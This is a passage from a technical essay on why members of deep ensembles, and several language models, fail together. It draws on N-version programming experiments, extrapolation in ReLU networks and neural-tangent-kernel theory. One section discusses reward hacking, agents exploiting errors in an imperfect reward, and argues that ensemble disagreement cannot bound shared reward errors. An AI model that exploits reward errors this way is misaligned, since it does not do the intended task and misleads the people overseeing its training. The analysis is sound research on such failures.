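Even with an outside standard, the shared error is hard to measure. Researchers often use a stronger model's score in place of an answer's true quality. If that score is too low, every ensemble member's score appears too high by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise with variance $\tau^2$ in the standard adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent variance of the shared error and leaves disagreement unchanged. Using a fifth model as the standard, they estimated that four models that score answers were equivalent to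 about 1.5 independent ones. Noise in the fifth model's scores would make this figure too low, while errors it shares with the other four would make it too high.

Two standards with independent errors would remove the effect of the noise. But the scores of the two models that Afrin and Shihab tried as standards had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. They consider the method more credible when the standards work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate model.

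### A method that assumes the shared error away

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a training method for agents that learn from an imperfect reward. Such an agent may exploit errors in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. Singha's method gives less weight to a reward when the members of an ensemble disagree or when human annotators give varying ratings. It relies on the assumption that

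$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat{R} - R^*\big| \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h),$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the reward that the agent receives, $R^*$ the true objective, $\sigma_m$ the standard deviation of the members' predictions and $\sigma_h$ that of the ratings. The function $f$ increases with both.

The shared error $c$ breaks this assumption because it is part of the left side, but $\sigma_m$ depends only on the individual errors. If the members agree among themselves and the annotators do too, the right side is close to the fixed number $f(0,0)$, while $c$ can have any size. Singha's choice of ensemble adds to the problem because its members learn to predict the total future reward from $\hat{R}$. Members that learned this perfectly would reproduce every error in $\hat{R}$ and agree completely. The ratings help when annotators hold different opinions, but not when they all make the same mistake.

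Singha reports that the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks with simulated annotators. This suggests that in those tasks the uncertainty was often high where the reward was wrong, but it is not evidence that the bound holds elsewhere.

### Why separate training does not make failures independent

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before deep ensembles. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a thousand, all three would fail together on one input in a billion.

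Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently do not generally fail independently. Let $q(x)$ be the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If $k$ programmers are a random sample, the chance that all their programs fail on this input is $q(x)^k$. Averaged over inputs, the chance is $\mathbb{E}[q^k]$, whereas independent failures would give $(\mathbb{E}[q])^k$. For $k \ge 2$,

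$$\mathbb{E}[q^k] \ge \big(\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^k,$$

and the two are equal only if practically every input is equally hard. For two programs, the difference is exactly the variance of $q$.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the chance of two tails is $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, not 0.25. The chance is higher because both coins are subject to the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

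The difference can be much larger for software. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, the hardest inputs each cause one program in ten to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, reaching that reliability takes seventeen programs. On an input that more than half of all programmers would handle incorrectly, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

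The same reasoning applies to deep ensembles, with random starts in place of programmers. Here $q(x)$ is the proportion of possible training runs whose network fails on $x$. Independent random starts make the failures independent for a given input, but they don't make all inputs equally hard.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

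Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, and on two of those tests, eight failed. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 126 tests, a tenth of the actual number.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so working in different places did not prevent shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded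 that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had limited their original conclusion to this one program, but the result held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Two or more of the 48 generated programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which Knight and Leveson had not considered a cause in their own experiment.

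Shared failures reduced the benefit of having several programs but did not eliminate it. A single generated program failed on 387 tests on average, while the majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

Programs that fail together may still give different wrong answers. In both experiments, a program failed a test if any of its 241 output values was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different outputs, and comparing those outputs would reveal a problem. The inequality gives the chance that no member is right, but the user's chance of noticing depends on how similar the wrong answers are. For a single yes-or-no decision, the wrong answers are always identical.

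### Pairwise correlations and joint failure

The pairwise correlation $\rho$ determines the error variance of an average, but not how often all members fail together. Suppose three members each fail half the time, and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. If all three fail independently, they fail together on one input in eight. If instead either exactly one member fails or all three do, with the four combinations equally likely, every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail together on one input in four. If the four equally likely combinations are no failures and each possible pair of failures, every pair is again uncorrelated, but the three never fail together.

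Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models no calculation from pairwise correlations can determine the chance of joint failure. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability $\alpha$. The chance that all $k$ models fail is then

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^k,$$

which never falls below $\pi$, however many models there are.

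A common alternative is to assume that difficulty varies smoothly. In the model of Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, each language model has a hidden score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

and answers a yes-or-no question wrongly if the score is below a threshold. $U$ is common to all models, $\xi_j$ is individual, and both follow a standard normal distribution. (Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the hidden scores, not between the errors themselves.) Even the best way of combining infinitely many models has an error rate of

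$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of one model and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and $\rho = 0.8$, the combination is still wrong about 17% of the time.

Chen found that a statistical model of this type underestimates joint failure. When 67 language models answered 330 mathematics problems, the prediction from their pairwise correlations was that all of them would fail on about 2% of the problems. They all failed on 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, but the 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) excludes the predicted rate. The gap was absent for randomly chosen pairs of language models and widened as Chen added more.

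The rate of joint failure also depended on how Chen asked the questions. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, the models almost never all failed, perhaps because with many models at least one is likely to guess correctly. Without the answer options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. An effective number of members calculated from $\rho$ may therefore be accurate for the average but understate the risk of the worst cases, in which every member fails.

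### Shared data and shared base models

A hard input is one shared cause of failure, but developers can also introduce others. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider classifiers built on the same base model, a network that someone has already pretrained on other data. For a fixed input, let $q_B$ be the chance that a network fine-tuned from base model $B$ fails. If $k$ networks start from one randomly chosen base model, the chance that all fail is $\mathbb{E}_B[q_B^k]$. With a separately trained base model for each, it is $(\mathbb{E}_B[q_B])^k$. The inequality is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, but the average is now over base models instead of inputs:

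$$\mathbb{E}_B[q_B^k] \ge \big(\mathbb{E}_B[q_B]\big)^k.$$

Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot, so that 90% of the networks fine-tuned from it fail on a certain input, while networks fine-tuned from the other base models never do. The average failure rate is 9%. Five networks with separate base models all fail with probability $0.09^5$, about 6 in a million. If the five share one base model, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.9^5$, about 6%, or 10,000 times higher. Cohen and colleagues point out that repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot repair such a blind spot.

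They make the same argument about training data. If a dataset happens to contain no members of a rare group, every network trained on it lacks the evidence needed to classify that group correctly, whatever its random start. More training runs help only when the failure depends on the random start. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of joint failure then falls exponentially with the number of runs, provided a single run is accurate enough on that input and its answer, for a given random start, rarely changes with the sample of data. If the shared base model or dataset fully determines the outcome, $q$ is always 0 or 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[q^k] = \mathbb{E}[q]$, so all $k$ members fail together as often as a single member fails.

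## Why do networks of the same design extrapolate alike?

Besides shared data and shared base models, a shared design can make ensemble members fail together. The members of a standard deep ensemble have the same architecture, which limits the functions they can represent, and the same training method, which favours some of those functions over others that fit the data equally well. If these two factors largely determine what a network predicts away from its training data, changing the random initialisation has little effect on those predictions.

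### Eight networks and two atoms

Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, demonstrated this on a problem small enough to plot. They trained networks to predict the energy of two identical atoms from the distance $r$ between them. The correct energies came from a standard formula, the Lennard-Jones potential,

$$E(r) = 4\epsilon\,(s^{12} - s^{6}), \qquad s = \sigma/r,$$

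with $\epsilon$ = 10.34 thousandths of an electronvolt and $\sigma$ = 0.34 nanometres, values that physicists use for argon. The energy is very high when the atoms are pressed together, reaches its minimum at about 0.38 nanometres and then climbs back towards zero. Kahle and Zipoli drew ten training points at random, and all ten fell between about 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres. They trained eight networks on these points, each with a single hidden layer of 64 units and its own random starting weights.

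Within the range of the training points, the average of the eight predictions was very accurate. Outside it, all eight departed from the true curve in nearly the same way. At long distances, the direction of the error depended on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units, whose output flattens for large inputs, predicted energies that were too low. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged, predicted energies that were too high, as did networks with CELU, a smoother variant.

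Kahle and Zipoli suspect that the ReLU and CELU networks continue the slope of the nearest training points. This would give energies that are too high, because the true curve given by the formula is still rising steeply at 0.45 nanometres but soon flattens. A straight line with the same slope would reach about +8.6 thousandths of an electronvolt at 0.68 nanometres, where the correct value is −0.6.

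A user who relied on disagreement to find inaccurate predictions would miss these errors. (Kahle and Zipoli call the misses false positives, but by the definitions in their own paper, a large error with a small spread is a false negative.)

The team then assigned each unit one of five activation functions at random. The eight predictions now spread out more at long distances, but at short distances their slopes all still tended to be too shallow. Mixing designs this way is a possible remedy, but it has drawbacks.

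Kahle and Zipoli also tried sampling 100 settings of the weights, according to how plausible each was given the data, instead of training each network with an optimizer. The networks' predictions then spread much more widely on both sides of the training range. This suggests that small networks can represent many different curves through the ten points, but that ordinary training repeatedly produces similar ones.

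### Metals, liquids and molecules

Kahle and Zipoli repeated the comparison with the forces on atoms in three realistic systems, again with eight networks each. To summarize the results, they looked for the smallest multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation that would cover the errors.

| System | Training data | Test data | Multiple that covers 90% of errors | Multiple that covers all errors |
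|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | Simulations at 300 to 1,000 kelvin | Simulations at up to 1,500 kelvin | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | The quarter of arrangements with the lowest energy | The other three quarters | 7.7 | None |
| Benzene molecule | The sixth of arrangements with the lowest energy | The other five sixths | 1.4 | 8.2 |

For water, no multiple covers all the errors because the networks agreed completely on some forces that they all predicted wrongly.

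If the networks' errors had been independent, the average of eight networks would typically have been wrong by about a third of the standard deviation across the networks. For aluminium and water, the errors were around ten times the standard deviation, so almost all of the error was shared. Disagreement was also nearly useless for finding the worst predictions in aluminium. The forces that Kahle and Zipoli selected for high disagreement had only marginally larger errors than the full set. The selection worked somewhat better for water.

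The benzene ensemble was not overconfident. It used NequIP networks instead of DeePMD, but the molecule and the source of the correct forces also differed, so we can't tell which of these changes was responsible. Kahle and Zipoli advise users to calibrate the ensemble for each system and architecture.

More recent ensembles show the same weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks of one design that predict how a bumper beam deforms in a collision. Their average prediction was off by only 2.89%. But on two of the five test simulations, the nine networks that had trained well agreed almost perfectly and shared a bias. At one point on the beam, the correct displacement lay within two standard deviations of the mean only 5% of the time.

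*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) examines ensembles of networks that predict quantities in particle physics. In one ensemble, each network strongly overestimated the largest values, and averaging their predictions did not change this bias. Another ensemble, whose networks had three layers of 128 units, had almost no bias, so the error depended on how the researchers built and trained the networks.

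### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

The behaviour that Kahle and Zipoli suspected in their ReLU networks has a mathematical basis. The output of a ReLU unit is a straight line with one kink, and a network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region it computes a linear function,

$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where $V$ and $a$ are constants for that region. Because the number of regions is finite, the outermost ones extend to infinity. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that anyone who moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the network's prediction follows a straight line.

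This alone doesn't show how soon the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost immediately outside the training data. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks there, the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved a version of this result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $v$ be a direction and $tv$ the input at distance $t$ along it. As $t$ grows,

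$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{for any } h > 0,$$

and the difference from $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The limiting slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction, which are the same for every member of an ensemble. In networks of ordinary size, the random start adds some difference in slope.

A straight line is the right continuation if the true function is linear in that direction. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated quadratic, cosine and square-root functions badly but could extrapolate linear functions well, though only if the training data covered all directions. The networks failed on linear functions when one input never varied in the data or when some inputs were always positive. Xu and colleagues compare such data to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features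 are missing.

### When slopes differ slightly

Members that follow straight lines with different slopes move apart, so their disagreement can grow without limit. To compare that growth with the growth of the error, take an example from Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*. They trained networks to predict $x^2$ from examples between −3 and 3. At the edge of the data the true slope is 6, so a ReLU network continues with approximately $6x - 9$. At a distance $h$ beyond the edge, the error is

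$$(3+h)^2 - (9+6h) = h^2.$$

Suppose five members all predict 9 at the edge of the training data and continue with slopes of 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2. The standard deviation of their predictions at distance $h$ beyond the edge is $0.14h$.

| Distance beyond the data | Correct value | Mean prediction | Error of the mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0.42 |
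| 10 | 169 | 69 | 100 | 1.41 |

Disagreement ranks these three inputs correctly, but the error rises from 7 to 71 times the standard deviation, so no fixed correction factor would make the ensemble well calibrated. If the true function levelled off at 9 beyond the data, the error would be $6h$, which is always about 42 times the standard deviation. A user could then correct for it, but finding the factor would require measurements from outside the training range.

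The ensembles that Rocha and colleagues trained behaved much like this. In one, six networks learned the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ on part of a ring around the origin. The researchers tested it on points further out, which they had divided into two groups for another purpose. The average distance to the nearest training point was 0.82 in one group and 1.16 in the other. Disagreement was higher in the more distant group (0.78 compared with 0.57), and so was the error (4.43 compared with 4.21), but the disagreement was far too low to warn a user adequately. The function's values lie between −1 and 1, so an error above 4 means that the predictions were outside this range.

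When the networks were trained on another function, $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, their disagreement at unseen distances was only 9% of their error. Rocha and colleagues explain that they disagreed so little because every ReLU network continued in a straight line in the same direction.

### Other activation functions and classifiers

The outputs of networks with sigmoid units level off instead, because each unit's output approaches a fixed value. One such network, which Rocha and colleagues trained on $x^2$, approached about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Because each member approaches its own constant, disagreement within an ensemble of these networks should stop growing at some distance, while the error continues to grow with $x^2$. Kurniawan and colleagues found a similar pattern for stretched and compressed carbon crystals, using networks with tanh units, but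 could not confirm that the units leveling off caused it.

GELU is a smooth activation function common in language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises in a nearly straight line on the other. A trained network usually contains some units that rise as the input increases and others that rise as it decreases, so its output can grow in both directions. Of 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on $x^2$, 14 grew in both directions. One network predicted about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$, where the correct value is 40,000. GELU networks can therefore have the same kind of shared error as ReLU networks.

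A ReLU classifier becomes extremely confident far from its training data in almost every direction. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Far from the data, each score changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows at a constant rate. Hein and colleagues proved that the probability of the leading class then approaches 100%.

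As inputs move away from the training data, disagreement between ensemble members falls to zero if they all favour the same class, but ends up high if they favour different classes. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves, under some assumptions about the weights, that the common uncertainty measures for ensembles of ReLU classifiers approach fixed values far from the data, so moving further away gives no additional warning.

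Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. An image can be very unlike the training data without being far from it in the theorem's sense.

### Networks with many inputs often revert to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a different pattern for images and text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, including photographs, medical images and product reviews. They measured how novel a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. As the inputs became more novel, the networks' predictions moved closer to one constant value.

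That value was often close to the best prediction that ignores the input altogether,

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct values in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. With squared error, $f^*$ is the average of the correct values. For a classifier with the usual loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

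Kang and colleagues trace the pattern to the way signals shrink as they pass through the network. A typical layer receives a list of numbers $\phi$, called features, and computes

$$\sigma(W\phi + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ a list of constants called biases and $\sigma$ the activation function. Training tends to produce matrices that respond strongly in only a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly in those directions. The features of a novel input lie partly outside them, so $W\phi$ is smaller. The next layer then receives a weaker signal and may weaken it again. If each of six layers passed on 70% of what it received, only 12% would be left at the end. The biases don't depend on the input, and eventually they determine most of the prediction.

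The researchers observed these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also calculated what a network would output if the signal disappeared and only the biases remained, and the result was close to $f^*$. They can only partly explain this. In a simplified model with one bias, the bias depends on the labels of the training examples that are hardest to separate, and it approximates $f^*$ if those examples contain the classes in the usual proportions.

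If all the members of an ensemble revert to $f^*$, they should disagree less as inputs become more novel, because $f^*$ depends on the training data and the loss but not on the random start. Kang and colleagues did not measure disagreement, but their result fits Xia and Bouganis's finding that every member spread its probability over many classes for most novel images. The entropy of those predictions was still a sign that the images were novel. Networks that also predict their own variance, as in the original deep ensemble recipe, can show a similar sign, since their best constant prediction has a large variance. But surrogates trained with squared error to output a single number would show neither sign, because they would all predict about the average yield for an unfamiliar protein.

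Developers can use this behaviour to make a network abstain more often on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each decision it could make about an image. Naming the right one of ten classes scored 1 point, naming a wrong one scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. Naming the same class for every image would score −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. As the images became more novel, the network's predictions moved towards these averages and it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

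Some unfamiliar inputs don't move predictions towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead the classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant. The altered images produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, perhaps because the alterations push features towards the directions in which the weights respond. In another case, a network that estimated people's ages reverted to the constant when photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages instead when they contained random specks, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. Several networks in an ensemble could learn such a shortcut from the same photographs.

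### Which pattern to expect

Rocha and colleagues argue that both patterns occur, but in different networks. They expect predictions to diverge from the truth along straight lines when a network has few input variables, no limit on its output and no normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Predictions are more likely to revert to a constant when the network has many input variables, uses normalization or outputs probabilities.

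These conditions are only a rough guide. Normalization can't be necessary for reversion, because Kang and colleagues saw the same trends in networks without it. Probabilities can't grow without limit, but Hein and colleagues proved that they can approach 100% for the wrong class. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when or how far a network will revert.

Reversion is less dramatic than a diverging line, but Rocha and colleagues consider it more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value. This concern is fair when someone uses the prediction itself, for example to decide on a treatment. It applies less to a search for high predictions, which passes over inputs with average scores. The inputs it selects are more likely to be exceptions to the pattern, such as the altered digits.

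### What very wide networks have in common

For networks with very many units in each layer, mathematicians can calculate the shared and individual errors almost exactly. The calculation uses the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

Here $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much the prediction at $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. The kernel therefore measures how much a training step that corrects the prediction at $x'$ also moves the prediction at $x$. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel depends on the random starting weights. As the width goes to infinity, it becomes the same for every random start and stays constant during training. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that the kernel then depends only on architectural choices, such as the depth, the activation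 function and the scale of the starting weights.

Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels (the correct values) and $f_0$ the random function that a member computes before training. If the members train to completion with squared error, each one ends up at

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + Q(x)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad Q(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

Training starts from the random function and adds a weighted sum of the corrections that the training examples require. The weights $Q(x)$ are the same for every member. Rearranging the terms gives

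$$f_\infty(x) = \underbrace{Q(x)Y}_{\text{same for all members}} + \underbrace{f_0(x) - Q(x)f_0(X)}_{\text{different for each member}}.$$

The random functions average to zero, so the mean of an infinite ensemble is $Q(x)Y$, and its shared error is $c(x) = Q(x)Y - y(x)$. The part that differs between members is the individual error $u_j(x)$. Its variance, which is the ensemble's disagreement, is

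$$\sigma^2(x) = K(x,x) + Q(x)K(X,X)Q(x)^{\top} - 2\,Q(x)K(X,x),$$

where $K$ is the covariance of the random functions before training.

The labels $Y$ appear in the mean but not in the variance. Suppose there is a single training example $x_1$ with label $Y$, and that $Q(x) = 0.6$, $K(x,x) = K(x_1,x_1) = 1$ and $K(x,x_1) = 0.5$. The ensemble's mean prediction is $0.6Y$ and its variance is $1 + 0.36 - 0.6 = 0.76$. Changing the label from 1 to 100 therefore moves the mean prediction from 0.6 to 60 but leaves the standard deviation at 0.87.

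How much the members of a very wide ensemble disagree depends on the new input $x$ and the training inputs $X$, but not on the training labels. For example, two sets of measurements might cover the same protein designs, with nearly equal yields in one set and yields that vary sharply from one design to the next in the other. A biochemist would be more cautious about predicting an untested design from the second set, but the ensemble would disagree by the same amount in both cases. Disagreement can therefore indicate that a new design is unlike the old ones, but not that the architecture is a poor match for the function, even when the training labels contain signs of this.

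The same is true of an ordinary Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, whose variance doesn't depend on the labels either. Earlier work by Lee and colleagues had shown that a standard ensemble trained with squared error doesn't match the uncertainty of any such process. He and colleagues corrected this by adding a fixed random function to each member. In the wide limit, the modified ensemble makes more cautious predictions, but its variance is

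$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

which again contains no labels.

### Networks of finite width and other losses

Real networks have a finite width, so their kernels differ slightly from one random start to the next. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated the terms that these differences add to the disagreement between ensemble members. One of the terms depends on the labels, but all of them shrink in proportion to one over the width. Disagreement in ordinary networks may therefore contain some information about the labels, but less as the networks get wider.

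In a small example with two-dimensional inputs, the term that remains in infinitely wide networks increased with distance from the data. The theory thus explains how disagreement can grow with that distance without revealing an error the members share, because only the shared error depends on the true function.

The variance formula holds for squared error. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the theory to classifiers, where variation between members also comes from the random function before training. The relation between that function and the trained network is more complicated, so the result about labels doesn't carry over automatically. In reinforcement learning, *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) treats the variance under squared error as the epistemic uncertainty that an infinite ensemble captures. This is reasonable for uncertainty from having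 too few examples, but it leaves out errors caused by the networks' design.

### An infinite ensemble equals one infinitely wide network

If training more members and building wider networks have the same effect, neither can correct an error that comes from the design. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved this equivalence for a simplified kind of network called a random feature model. Its prediction is

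$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \phi(\omega_i, x)\,\theta_i.$$

The inner weights $\omega_i$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the outer weights $\theta_i$. Dern and colleagues consider models with more features than training examples ($D > N$), which can fit the data exactly. Of the exact fits, training finds the one with the smallest outer weights.

Under mild assumptions, they proved that the average of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features,

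$$h_\infty(x) = k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where $k$ is a kernel determined by the distribution of the random features. This holds at every input, however far it lies from the training data. In an illustration with six training points, the average of 10,000 models was visually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model.

It follows that the variance between members is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

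Dern and colleagues interpret the variance of an ensemble's predictions as how much they would expect a single model's prediction to change if the model were much larger. A small variance means that a larger model of the same kind would predict about the same value, which is not evidence that the value is correct.

Labels do affect the variance in this model, but in a limited way. If the features follow a normal distribution,

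$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}\,\big(k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,k(X,x)\big).$$

The labels affect the disagreement only through $\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2$, which measures how large and irregular the fitted function is. They scale the disagreement by the same factor at every input, so they can't change which inputs have the most. In this special case, the term in brackets is the variance of a Gaussian process, which supports using disagreement to measure uncertainty. With the features that ReLU units produce, however, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's variance.

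The equivalence is exact only for models without regularization, and random feature models leave out much of what real networks learn. Dern and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. Ensembles were about as accurate as single networks with the same total number of weights. Dern and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Abe and colleagues, in which an ensemble's predictions closely followed those of a larger single network, even on novel images. These results are consistent with Kirsch's hypothesis that a wide network already behaves like an average of smaller ones.

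### Errors that survive a change of design

Networks of different designs can make similar errors, which suggests that architecture isn't the main source of shared error. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) compared models that predict the pattern of stress in a loaded material. The networks came from three architecture families and used two loss functions, but the errors of any two had a correlation between 0.86 and 0.96. The errors of a kernel method, which isn't a neural network, had correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with those of the networks.

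Across three of the model types, the shared component accounted for 90% of the average squared error. With a typical error of 4.7% per model and an average correlation of about 0.9, even an infinite ensemble would still have an error of

$$4.7\% \times \sqrt{0.9} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The test inputs resembled the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the designs would compare on novel inputs. Kahle and Zipoli's results with atoms are evidence that, on novel inputs, the activation function can reverse the direction of the error. But the stress models had the same training data and task, and a new architecture did not remove the errors that came with that data and task.

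## What does starting from the same pretrained model add?

The members of many ensembles share a design and a dataset, and also start from the same pretrained weights. Pretraining a language or image model is expensive, so developers usually pretrain or download one network, the base model, and make every ensemble member from a copy of it. They replace each copy's last layer with a new one that has random weights, then fine-tune the copy (train it further on data for the task). The members differ only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples, whereas in the original deep ensemble recipe every weight starts at random.

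Pretraining each member separately multiplies the compute needed. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the early language model BERT 25 times from different random seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

### How copies inherit a blind spot

A base model turns an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$, and the new last layer computes the prediction from them. Suppose the developers freeze the base model and train only the last layer. Member $j$ then predicts

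$$f_j(x) = w_j^{\top}\phi(x),$$

and only the weights $w_j$ differ between members. If a novel input $x$ has the same features as a familiar input $x'$, then $f_j(x) = f_j(x')$ for every member. Training has already made the members agree on $x'$, so they also agree on $x$, whatever its correct value is.

For example, a protein model might produce nearly the same features for a stable protein that yields 7 grams per litre and for a mutant that falls apart. Any final layer that correctly predicts 7 for the stable protein will also predict about 7 for the mutant. Starting the final layer from different random weights can't prevent this, because the information that distinguishes the two proteins doesn't reach that layer, and the members differ only there. The ten yield predictors of Caron and colleagues could all make this kind of error because they use the same pretrained encoder.

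Young's formula for linear models also applies here, with features in place of inputs. If members' last layers all fit the training examples exactly, they disagree about a novel input only if its features point in a direction that those examples don't cover. A large enough training set may leave no such direction. BERT represents a piece of text with 768 features, and many fine-tuning datasets have far more examples than that. The last layer then usually has a single best setting, and training moves every member towards it.

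Developers often fine-tune the whole network, which lets each copy also change its features. How much those features can change depends on how far the copy's weights move from their pretrained values.

### Fine-tuned copies stay close together

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang measured the effect of starting from the same pretrained model in image networks. They fine-tuned copies of a pretrained network on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and sketches, and trained other networks on the same images from random weights.

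For clip art, the weights of two fine-tuned copies ended up 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. Each fine-tuned copy was about 157 units from the base model. If the copies had moved in unrelated directions, they would have been about 222 units apart, so they moved partly in the same direction. The distances differed less for chest X-rays (200 and 255 units), but the fine-tuned copies still had much more similar features than the networks trained from scratch. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two fine-tuned copies scored between 0.16 and 0.82, depending on the layer, and two networks trained from scratch scored below 0.05. The fine-tuned copies also made more of their mistakes on the same images.

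Neyshabur and colleagues then blended the weights of two trained networks, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

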